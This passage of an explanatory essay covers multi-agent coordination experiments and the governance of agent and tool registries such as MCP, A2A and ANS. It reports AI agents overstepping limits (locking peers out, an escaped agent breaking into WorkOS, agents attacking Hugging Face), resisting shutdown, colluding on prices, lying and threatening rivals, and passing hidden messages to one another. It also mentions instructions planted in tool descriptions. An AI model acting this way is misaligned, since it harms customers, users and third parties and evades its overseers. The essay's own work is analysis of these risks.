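The models differed much more in how the conflict ended. One agent could end it by force, locking the others out; all but one could give up; or all three could accept a truce. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

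In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide, which is about the best they could have done. But the 98% also includes some runs in which a Mythos 5 agent locked the others out and later restored their access.

A single record could not have settled this, since the agents were already working on one program on one machine. A lock or optimistic concurrency control would only make them take turns overwriting one another, as with the meeting titles in the office calendar. A rule that the first finished conversion must stand would stop the fighting, but the language would then depend on which agent finished first. Better information could make the agents less hostile, but they still would not know which language to use. The fighting often stopped once they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't attackers.

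Three separate copies would work if each user only wanted a version to try out. If the program has to run in one language, someone with the authority to choose must pick it, and the write rule can then enforce that choice.

### When a truce fails the users

Some Mythos 5 agents tried to settle the matter themselves with a contest, testing how well the program performed in each language and agreeing to keep the winner. In one case, the agent assigned to Rust proposed the contest after reasoning that Rust would probably win. It also noted in its private reasoning that it should avoid appearing to pick measurements that suited it. The other two agents lost, conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

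*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for. Nobody had asked the users whether they would accept the result. They might have been happy with it if they all worked for the same company and cared mainly about speed, but they may have had other reasons for their choice, such as which language their staff could maintain. These agents conceded the entire task, but an agent that negotiates for someone needs to know what it may concede.

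Agreement between agents can also hurt people who have no agent in the discussion. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, bought it at the same cost and tried to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings, so a shared record was enough for them to avoid conflict at their customers' expense.

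These results don't show how often agents will fight in ordinary use. As the commentary stresses, the researchers chose the contradictory instructions and gave the agents enough control over the machine to lock each other out. The 98% figure for Mythos 5 describes only how fights end once they have started under those conditions. The agents in each run were also copies of one Claude model, and agents from different companies may understand one another less well.

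Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, though it doesn't describe the case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports an unplanned fight. Agents working on mathematics problems sometimes started in the same folder by accident, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many of them shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Separate folders and request limits should have been enough to prevent this conflict over resources. It is one incident, but it shows that such fights don't require opposed instructions.

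### Agreeing on a winner without discussion

Agents that want the same outcome may need neither a coordinator nor a negotiation if each can predict what the others will decide. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, tested this with simulated robots on a grid. Each robot has to reach a different goal, and the team finishes when the last one arrives. All the agents have the same map and distances, and each shares its ranking of the goals once.

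If two robots want the same goal, each consults its own copy of the same language model about which of them should have it. If both copies name the same robot, the conflict is over. Otherwise they wait one step and try again, and if they still disagree, a random draw decides. Suppose both robots want goal G:

| | Steps to G | Steps to H |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Robot 2 | 4 | 8 |

A fixed rule gives the goal to the robot with the lowest number. Robot 1 then takes G, robot 2 has to walk to H, and the team needs eight steps. If both models assign G to robot 2 instead, the team needs five.

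The seven models produced 8,511 conflicts, most of them between two robots. With five of the models, the agents agreed at the first attempt more than 90% of the time. The rate was highest with Gemma 4 12B, at 99.0%, and was 60.6% with Llama 3.1 8B. With all seven models, runs finished sooner on average than with the fixed rule from the same rankings, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps. The number of runs that did not finish within 100 steps fell from 37 to 9 out of 3,500.

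This is good evidence that copies of one model can often reach the same sensible decision separately, but weaker evidence that a model's judgement is better than a fixed rule, because the rule in the comparison ignored distance. The agents' instructions already listed how well the team would do under each choice, so a better rule could pick the choice with the best result and use the robots' numbers only to break ties. Every agent would then reach the same answer by arithmetic, without a language model.

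A coordinator could do even better by choosing all the goals together. The best possible assignment took 13.17 steps on average, compared with 13.74 and 13.78 for the two best models. That difference is small, and it might be worth accepting for robots that often lose contact, so that they don't depend on one machine.

Sinishaw and colleagues also gave every agent the same reward for finishing quickly as a team, so a robot lost nothing by letting another go first. If two robots had different owners who each wanted their own robot to arrive early, both agents would have a reason to name themselves to go first.

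### When every agent makes the same choice

The similarity that helps agents name the same winner hinders them when they need to do different things. Anthropic saw 18 of 30 agents choose the same name for their separate lines of work on a game. In another test, agents that shared a job queue and had no other way to coordinate flooded it with requests. In one run, the queue accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

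Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, measured the losses from such behaviour. Sixteen agents each have one job to complete on one of two servers. Server A can complete six jobs per round and server B can complete two. The agents choose a server at the same time and can't exchange messages.

In one test, sixteen agents running GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. They all went to server A, which rejected ten of them. Those ten switched to server B, which rejected eight, and those eight went back to A. The agents completed 14 jobs in three rounds, although the servers could have handled all 16 in two. The jobs finished sooner when the researchers hid the counts, because most of the rejected agents tried A again instead of switching.

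The main experiment added a breakdown. Server A failed and then recovered, but the status report ran two rounds late and still listed it as unavailable. With nine jobs and one round left, the researchers showed all nine agents a correct record that A had just completed a job. If *m* agents then choose A and the rest choose B, the number of completed jobs is:

*C* = min(*m*, 6) + min(9 − *m*, 2)

Sending six or seven requests to A completes eight jobs, the most possible. Sending all nine completes six and leaves B idle.

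GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their requests to A and completed 6.00 to 6.04 jobs on average. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to B and averaged 4.88. If each agent had chosen A at random with a probability of about 0.74, the average would have been 7.40.

Selfishness doesn't explain the crowding. Even a purely selfish agent that expects the other eight to choose A should switch to B, where it is certain to succeed, because its chance at A is only two in three. The agents got identical information, ran on the same model and reached the same conclusion. Telling them that nine agents were competing didn't solve the problem for either of the two models tested.

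The shared record still helped some groups. It raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average from 2.12 jobs to 6.00, because most agents didn't use server A without it. It removed the mistake caused by an outdated report, leaving a conflict over A's six places. When the researchers cut A's capacity to three, sharing the record lowered GPT-6 Luna's average from 4.71 jobs to 3.75, because it drew nearly all the agents to a server that could serve only a third of them.

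What did help some models was a reason to behave differently. The researchers gave each agent a number between 0 and 1, with no explanation:

| Average jobs completed, out of eight | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| The same number for all nine agents | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| A different number for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

In the last two rows, agents used the same set of numbers and sent about the same share of all requests to A. Only the grouping differed, so the gain must have come from differences between agents in the same group. Unexplained numbers made no difference to Claude Haiku 5.5 and little to GPT-6 Luna. An explicit rule worked more reliably for some models. When the researchers told agents with a number below 0.22 to choose B and the others to choose A, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 obeyed exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. They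 fell short of eight because chance determined how many agents had a low number.

Crowding doesn't always waste capacity. The groups lost nothing by all choosing A when only six jobs were left or when they had a second round to try again. Operators should therefore check whether demand fits the capacity before worrying that every agent does the same thing.

Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinator that assigns one job at a time and updates the remaining capacity before assigning the next, but they haven't tested one. A shared list might do the same if agents had to claim places on it one by one. The first six agents could take server A, the next two would see that only B had room, and the ninth would learn immediately that both were full. This would use all the capacity, but as with the office calendar, the ninth job might be the most important.

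## A central registry for AI agents, and who would control it

The queues and calendars in these experiments each had an owner who could set up a shared list and make every agent use it. Agents that meet on the open Internet have no common owner and may not know whom they are dealing with. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes an incident at WorkOS, which makes login software. On 30 October 2026 an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment broke into a tool used by the company's sales staff and copied a large number of records. WorkOS couldn't trace the agent's owner, and learned who it was only because the researcher read the company's first notice and took responsibility.

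### What needs a common answer

Suppose an agent asks a hotel for a room on behalf of a traveller called Mei. The hotel's agent may need to answer five questions, only some of which need the same answer everywhere.

| Question | Does everyone need the same answer? |
|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | Yes. A name must lead everyone to the same agent, though one agent can have several names |
| Who is responsible for it? | Yes, though the answer can include several parties, such as Mei and the company that runs the agent |
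| What may it do? | No. Mei decides what it can spend, and the hotel decides what it can book |
| Which other agents and tools exist? | No. Catalogues can differ, as shops do |
| Who has the room? | Yes, but only for that room on that night |

A central registry would mainly have to establish each agent's name and who is responsible for it. It wouldn't need to track scarce things such as hotel rooms and airline seats, because each hotel or airline already decides who has them.

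Suppose Mei wants to cancel her agent's authority to book hotels. If the hotel checks every request with a central server, the cancellation works immediately, but no agent can book anything while the server is down. The server could instead issue 24-hour permits that the hotel can check without contacting it. If agents renew only when their permits expire, and expiry times are spread evenly over the day, a two-hour outage stops about one agent in twelve. But a cancelled permit remains usable for another 12 hours on average. For permits that last *L* hours and an outage of *h* hours, the share of agents affected is *h*/*L* and the average delay in cancelling is *L*/2, so longer permits reduce the disruption from outages but delay cancellation.

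### A registry of tools

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI applications to tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 and gave it in 2025 to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open source projects. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools through this standard, such as weather forecasts or database searches. The MCP Registry lists these servers, so it covers tools rather than agents.

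At the launch, Model Context Protocol (2025) described the registry as a "single source of truth". Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains how little of the work the registry itself does:

1. A developer proves control of a GitHub account or a domain, which becomes part of the server's name, as in io.github.ann/dates.
2. The developer publishes an entry that gives the location of the code, perhaps on npm, and instructions for running it.
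3. Marketplaces copy new entries about once an hour and can add ratings and security checks.
4. An AI application searches a marketplace and gets the code from npm.

Two strangers can both publish a server called *dates* in the Model Context Protocol registry, as they can in gem.coop's namespaces. Under the registry's moderation policy, its maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but keep buggy servers and those with security vulnerabilities. Removal normally changes an entry's status to "deleted" and leaves its data readable, so each marketplace decides whether to drop the server. A developer who objects can open an issue on GitHub, but the policy has no outside panel like those that decide disputes over .com names.

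More than a year after the registry launched, its documentation still describes it as a preview that may lose data. Anthropic counted more than 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits in 2025, which indicates the protocol's popularity but not how many people rely on the registry.

### A card on every domain

*Agent2Agent* (A2A), which Google published in 2025, lets agents with different owners give one another tasks. Each agent has an *agent card*, a file that lists what it can do and how to contact it. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the card has the same path on every domain. If Mei's agent knows the hotel's domain, hotel.example, it can find the card at hotel.example/.well-known/agent-card.json without using a registry. Companies can also keep their own registries of cards.

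Under A2A, agents share only the card's format, its path and the domain name system. Only the hotel, or someone with power over its website or domain, can remove the hotel's card. There is therefore no central operator who could abuse the record, but also none who could take down a card that makes false claims.

A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the standard and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services. Outside counts are less impressive. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) found that five of 22 AI firms used it. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, from the online services directory APIs.io, found agent cards from 421 providers, but only 258 passed every check against the specification. Public cards miss agents that companies use privately, so actual use is probably higher. Even a standard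 with no central registry needs its users to agree on the format, and many providers don't fully follow A2A's.

### Names that identify an owner

An A2A card doesn't prove who is behind an agent. The *Agent Name Service* (ANS) tries to do this by tying every agent to a domain. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, describe the procedure:

1. The owner asks a *registration authority* to register an agent. The authority supplies a test value, and the owner publishes it in the domain's records or on its website to prove control.
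2. The authority has a certificate issued for a name that includes the agent's version, such as ans://v1.0.0.booking.hotel.example. Every change to the agent's software requires a new version and a new registration.
3. The authority records the event in a public log, which works much like Go's log of packages.
4. Anyone who deals with the agent can check the certificate alone, the certificate and the domain's records, or both of these and the log.

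Courtney and colleagues motivate this with a payment agent that has to send $50,000 to a supplier. A fraudster sets up a similar-looking domain with a valid web certificate, and the payment agent can't tell the difference. Basic ANS registration doesn't solve this problem, because the fraudster controls the fraudulent domain and could register it too. Evidence of which organisation owns the domain would help, such as a Legal Entity Identifier (a code that identifies a company in official records), but providing it is optional. The original design, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), made the authority responsible for validating the legal entity. The newer version makes registration cheaper and gives the authority less discretion, but registration proves less about who is behind a domain.

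The new design lets anyone run a registration authority with its own log. Agents' software determines which authorities to trust by using a "Federation Registry" that holds the certificates of all compliant authorities. The design therefore still has a central list, but of authorities rather than agents, and whoever keeps it could exclude an entire authority. The DNS has the same structure, with a small root above many independent domains.

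ANS began at GoDaddy, which sells domain names. On 10 November 2026 it became a Linux Foundation project with eleven supporting organisations and a technical steering committee. Its specifications are still drafts. According to CircleID, a June review found that the sample software used mock cryptography, so it was a demonstration that could not be trusted with $50,000.

ANS also has competitors. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes about six proposals for putting agents in the DNS, including one from Verisign. One project, Groundmark, has no central registration authority. The agent signs its request, the domain's records hold its public key, and an identity service that must disclose its methods vouches for the operator. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops Internet standards, held a special session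 on the subject in July but had not formed a working group by September. If several schemes survive, an owner who cancels an agent in one but forgets to cancel it in another will create a copy conflict over whether the agent is still valid.

### Directories without one keeper

AGNTCY, a project that Cisco started and the Linux Foundation now hosts, spreads its directory over many servers. It identifies each agent's record by a hash of the contents, so changing a record changes its identifier. Users can find which servers hold records for a certain skill through a shared lookup system. Anyone can still publish a record that falsely claims to be the hotel's, because the hash doesn't show who wrote it. The directory can now address this by verifying ANS identities, which means relying on somebody else's registration authority.

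NANDA, a research project that began at MIT, has a small index. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar et al., 2025) proposes that the index only link an agent's name to a signed description, which the agent's owner or a third party hosts. An agent can then change its address or skills without updating the index.

| Design | What is central | What others control | Who runs it | Disputes and removals | Use in late 2026 |
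|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Names and locations of tools | Code, ratings, security checks | Maintainers from several companies | Maintainers mark entries as deleted; appeals go through GitHub | Still a preview |
| A2A agent cards | Format and path | Each owner's card | The Agentic AI Foundation manages the standard | Owners remove their own cards | 258 providers with valid cards in one count |
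| ANS | Checks on ownership, the log and the list of trusted authorities | Agents and search services | Linux Foundation project; anyone may run an authority | Authorities cancel registrations and log this | Early; eleven supporters |
| AGNTCY | Record format and lookup method | Records on each server | Linux Foundation project; anyone may run a server | Each server's operator decides | Early; works with ANS identities |
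| NANDA | Small index of names | Signed descriptions | Research project | The index can drop a link, but the description stays online | Research prototypes |

The five centralise names, formats or proofs, but none is a single database that controls everything about all agents. They leave the choice of an agent to someone else, and that choice may matter more to the hotel. *Agentic Resource Discovery* (ARD) is a search standard that lets an AI application describe a task and get back a list of agents or tools that could do it. Bu, Guha and Smith (2026) still label it a proposal in *ARD Specification*. Microsoft expects many competing search services, but acknowledges in *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* that "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set."

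### The power to exclude

Anthropic's terms allow it to remove software from its directories "at any time for any reason". A shop can do much the same with its products, and a developer whom Anthropic turns away can use another directory. That alternative is a good check on Anthropic's control as long as users look in more than one directory.

It stops working when software depends on one list by default. Google sells companies an agent registry that can also enforce rules about which outside services their agents may contact. A company has good reason to want this after an incident like the one at WorkOS. But if most companies adopted the same approved list, a developer who wasn't on it would lose access to their agents. Ruby Central similarly kept much of its power through a default address.

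A search service can exclude an agent by ranking it low, without deleting anything. If Mei's agent considers only the first five hotels it receives, a hotel ranked fortieth is effectively unlisted. Open data lets researchers compare the full list with the search results, but they can't tell from that comparison whether the hotel came fortieth because it was unsuitable or because a competitor had paid for a better place.

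ANS has a rule for one kind of exclusion. If a new operator registers an agent on a domain that already has an active registration under another owner, the authority must cancel the old registration. This protects a domain's buyer against the previous owner's agent. But a thief who took over a domain could use the same rule to have the real owner's registration cancelled, and the public log would record the cancellation but not prevent it.

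### The power to observe

The operator of a registry that agents consult before every deal can learn who does business with whom. The terms of Model Context Protocol (2025) allow maintainers to monitor use of the registry to ensure quality and compliance. What they can see is limited, because anyone can copy the data without logging in, and applications are supposed to search the marketplaces' copies. Most requests to the registry therefore come from marketplaces fetching updates. ANS offers similar protection through signed receipts, which let someone check a log entry without contacting the log.

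These copies don't help if the marketplace itself is watching. The risk is greater with ARD than with the DNS because an ARD search describes a task. A DNS lookup reveals that someone visited a law firm's website, while a search for "an agent that can contest a dismissal" reveals why. A company can run its own search service to keep such requests private, but Mei probably can't.

A public log is the usual protection against secret changes, but it also reveals information. ANS logs let anyone read an agent's full registration history anonymously. Since every software change needs a new registration, a competitor could see how often a company updates its agent, and perhaps that it made three hurried changes on the day of a security problem.

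### The power to charge

None of the designs requires a large fee, but ANS requires a domain, and GoDaddy sells domains. CircleID points out this commercial interest. The interest doesn't make the design bad, since most businesses already have a domain and can choose among many sellers.

Owners of domain names can't choose among operators of the same top-level domain. ICANN removed the price limit on .org in 2019, and later that year the nonprofit that ran .org agreed to a sale to a private equity firm for more than $1.1 billion. Charities objected that they couldn't move away from addresses they had used for decades. ICANN withheld its consent in 2020 and the sale failed, so in this case ICANN's outside authority checked the operator better than the charities' right to leave did.

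Agents could become more dependent on their addresses than charities are. Courtney and colleagues expect scoring services to attach an agent's reputation to its domain, so that the agent keeps its history when its software changes. If moving to a new domain would cost a business $5,000 in lost orders, the business would rather pay an extra $4,000 to keep its domain, even if the domain costs only a few dollars to maintain. Attaching the reputation to a Legal Entity Identifier would reduce this lock-in, because the business could take its history to another domain.

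### The power to change the rules

In July 2025, A2A changed the path for agent cards from agent.json to agent-card.json. APIs.io still found 36 providers that had missed the update and were using the old path. This small change probably wasn't meant to exclude anyone, but new software won't look for agents at the old path.

The MCP registry's maintainers can change its terms by posting a notice, and anyone who keeps using the registry accepts the new terms. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which hosts both MCP and A2A, has 305 member organisations, and this shared governance is supposed to prevent any single company from rewriting the standards for its own benefit.

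This protects companies from one another better than it protects people who have no seat. A rule that every agent must have a costly audit might suit all the large members but shut out a twelve-room hotel. The hotel could fork the open standard, but it would have to persuade others to move too, as gem.coop did.

### The power of a government over the keeper

In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions. Developers lost access to their private projects, some with little warning. MCP server names can depend on GitHub accounts, so similar restrictions could now affect an AI tool as well as its code. The registry's terms follow California law and exclude users barred by applicable law.

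Identifying agents by domain doesn't avoid the problem of central control. In 2012 American authorities seized bodog.com, a gambling site's address, through Verisign, which runs the .com registry, although the owner had registered it with a Canadian company. Under ANS, an agent whose domain was seized would also lose its identity.

Dividing authority among several keepers helps if they are independent enough to refuse a government's demands. ICANN refused to disconnect Russia partly because it lacked the authority to do everything Ukraine had asked. But GitHub, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, GoDaddy, Verisign and the Linux Foundation are all American. A committee of American organisations may stop any one member from dominating the others, but that may not make a government order easier to resist. Foreign registration authorities would be a better safeguard if other countries' agents accepted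 their certificates.

Some government orders are also legitimate. If a court finds that an agent is stealing money, its victims will want someone to be able to disconnect it. A record that no authority can change, such as a blockchain name, protects thieves as well as dissidents. A fairer system could require a published order, a chance to appeal and a log entry for every removal, with a short delay in publishing any entry that would reveal an active investigation.

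### The case for common infrastructure

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that safer models alone won't be enough. Even a well-behaved agent can't assure a hotel that somebody will pay if its user has told it to commit fraud. The paper proposes shared systems outside the agents to link actions to the agents and people responsible, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm. Detection and repair could include reporting incidents and reversing an agent's actions.

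The WorkOS incident shows why the first purpose matters and why it is hard to achieve. An agent that breaks into a system has no reason to identify itself, and one that escapes from a test may have no identification. A registry would have helped WorkOS only if its sales tool had refused unidentified agents, or if the researcher's equipment had marked all the agent's traffic. Identification works best when services require it, but then any agent without it loses access. Making the registry more useful for accountability therefore gives its keeper more power to exclude agents.

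Services could soften this by asking for more proof as the risk rises. The hotel might answer questions about breakfast from any agent, but require a responsible person for a booking and a verified company for an order of 200 rooms. Chan and colleagues also suggest building on existing login systems, which don't all depend on one provider. Their argument is much stronger for common ways to prove identity than for a single registry of all agents.

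### The warning about shared failures

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents with similar designs or shared connections can fail together, and that errors can spread through a network of agents. Chan co-wrote both papers, so they don't represent opposing camps. The availability arithmetic from Amazon's outage applies directly to a registry. The Model Context Protocol working group aims for at least 99.9% uptime, which allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year. That is tolerable for a list that marketplaces copy, but it would be a lot for a service that every payment depended on.

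A false record could do more harm than a missing one. Courtney and colleagues describe "two chokepoints" in ANS, the registration authority and the log. They point out that a stolen signing key would make every record in the log untrustworthy. If a million agents relied on that log, their owners would all have to find another basis for trust at the same time.

Agents bring a further risk because they read text in a way that ordinary software doesn't. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), warns that something in a widely shared environment could make many agents misbehave at once. In one incident, OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face left one another messages in file names inside a package manager. Some gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue. A tool registry also contains text that agents read. A harmful instruction hidden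 in a popular tool's description could reach many agents through the marketplaces that copy the description, though the marketplaces' security checks might catch it first.

These examples don't prove that agents would be safer without a registry. The OpenAI agents had no official channel for coordination and made their own. Independent networks can also fail together if they run the same software, as Internet routers did in 2025. The warning does support a small record, copies that work during an outage, and checks that don't all depend on the same system. Anderson similarly recommends monitoring agents with AI models different from the agents' own, ideally from different families.

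### When the strongest agent wins

Removing the record-keeper can leave another kind of concentrated power, because agents that negotiate aren't equally strong. Part of the difference has nothing to do with skill. Suppose a seller's cost is *c*, a buyer values the item at *v*, and they would gain *s* and *b* if they dealt with somebody else instead. If they split the additional gain from this deal equally, the price is:

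*p* = (*c* + *v* + *s* − *b*) / 2

If the seller's cost is $50, the buyer's value is $70 and neither has an alternative, the price is $60 and each gains $10. If the seller could gain $12 from another customer, the price rises to $66 and the buyer gains only $4. A large hotel chain with many potential guests can therefore get better terms than Mei even if their agents are equally good.

Better agents can widen the gap. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had different language models bargain as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some models got significantly better deals than others, and some agents made costly mistakes, such as spending more than their budget. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees. People with the stronger model got better deals on average, and those with the weaker one generally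 didn't notice their disadvantage. The participants were colleagues trading inexpensive things, so the experiment can't show how large the difference would be in an ordinary market. But it suggests that people may not complain about a bad agent, because they never see the deal a better one would have made.

Ruthlessness can also give an agent an advantage. Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to business training and to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without either. Owners who try to protect their agents from exploitation may therefore make them more likely to exploit others.

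The usual reply is that Mei can rent the same model as the hotel chain, whereas she can't choose a different root for the DNS. This is a real advantage of bargaining, but it depends on the model's price. Suppose a better agent costs an extra $1,000 a year and gains its user $5 per booking. A chain with 100,000 bookings a year would gain $500,000, but a traveller with 20 would gain only $100. If both decide sensibly, the chain will buy the better agent and the traveller won't, even with equal access. The evidence so far shows that stronger agents get better terms, but not that they win every negotiation or that the winners go on to dominate a market. Mei can still refuse a bad offer if she has another hotel to choose.

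A shared record can reduce the gap by removing some matters from the negotiation. If every hotel had to publish one price for each room and charge it to everyone, Mei's agent would only have to compare prices. But published prices helped Anthropic's selling agents match one another to the penny. And the chain could still have more influence than Mei over the rules of the price list, particularly if it belonged to the foundation that wrote them.
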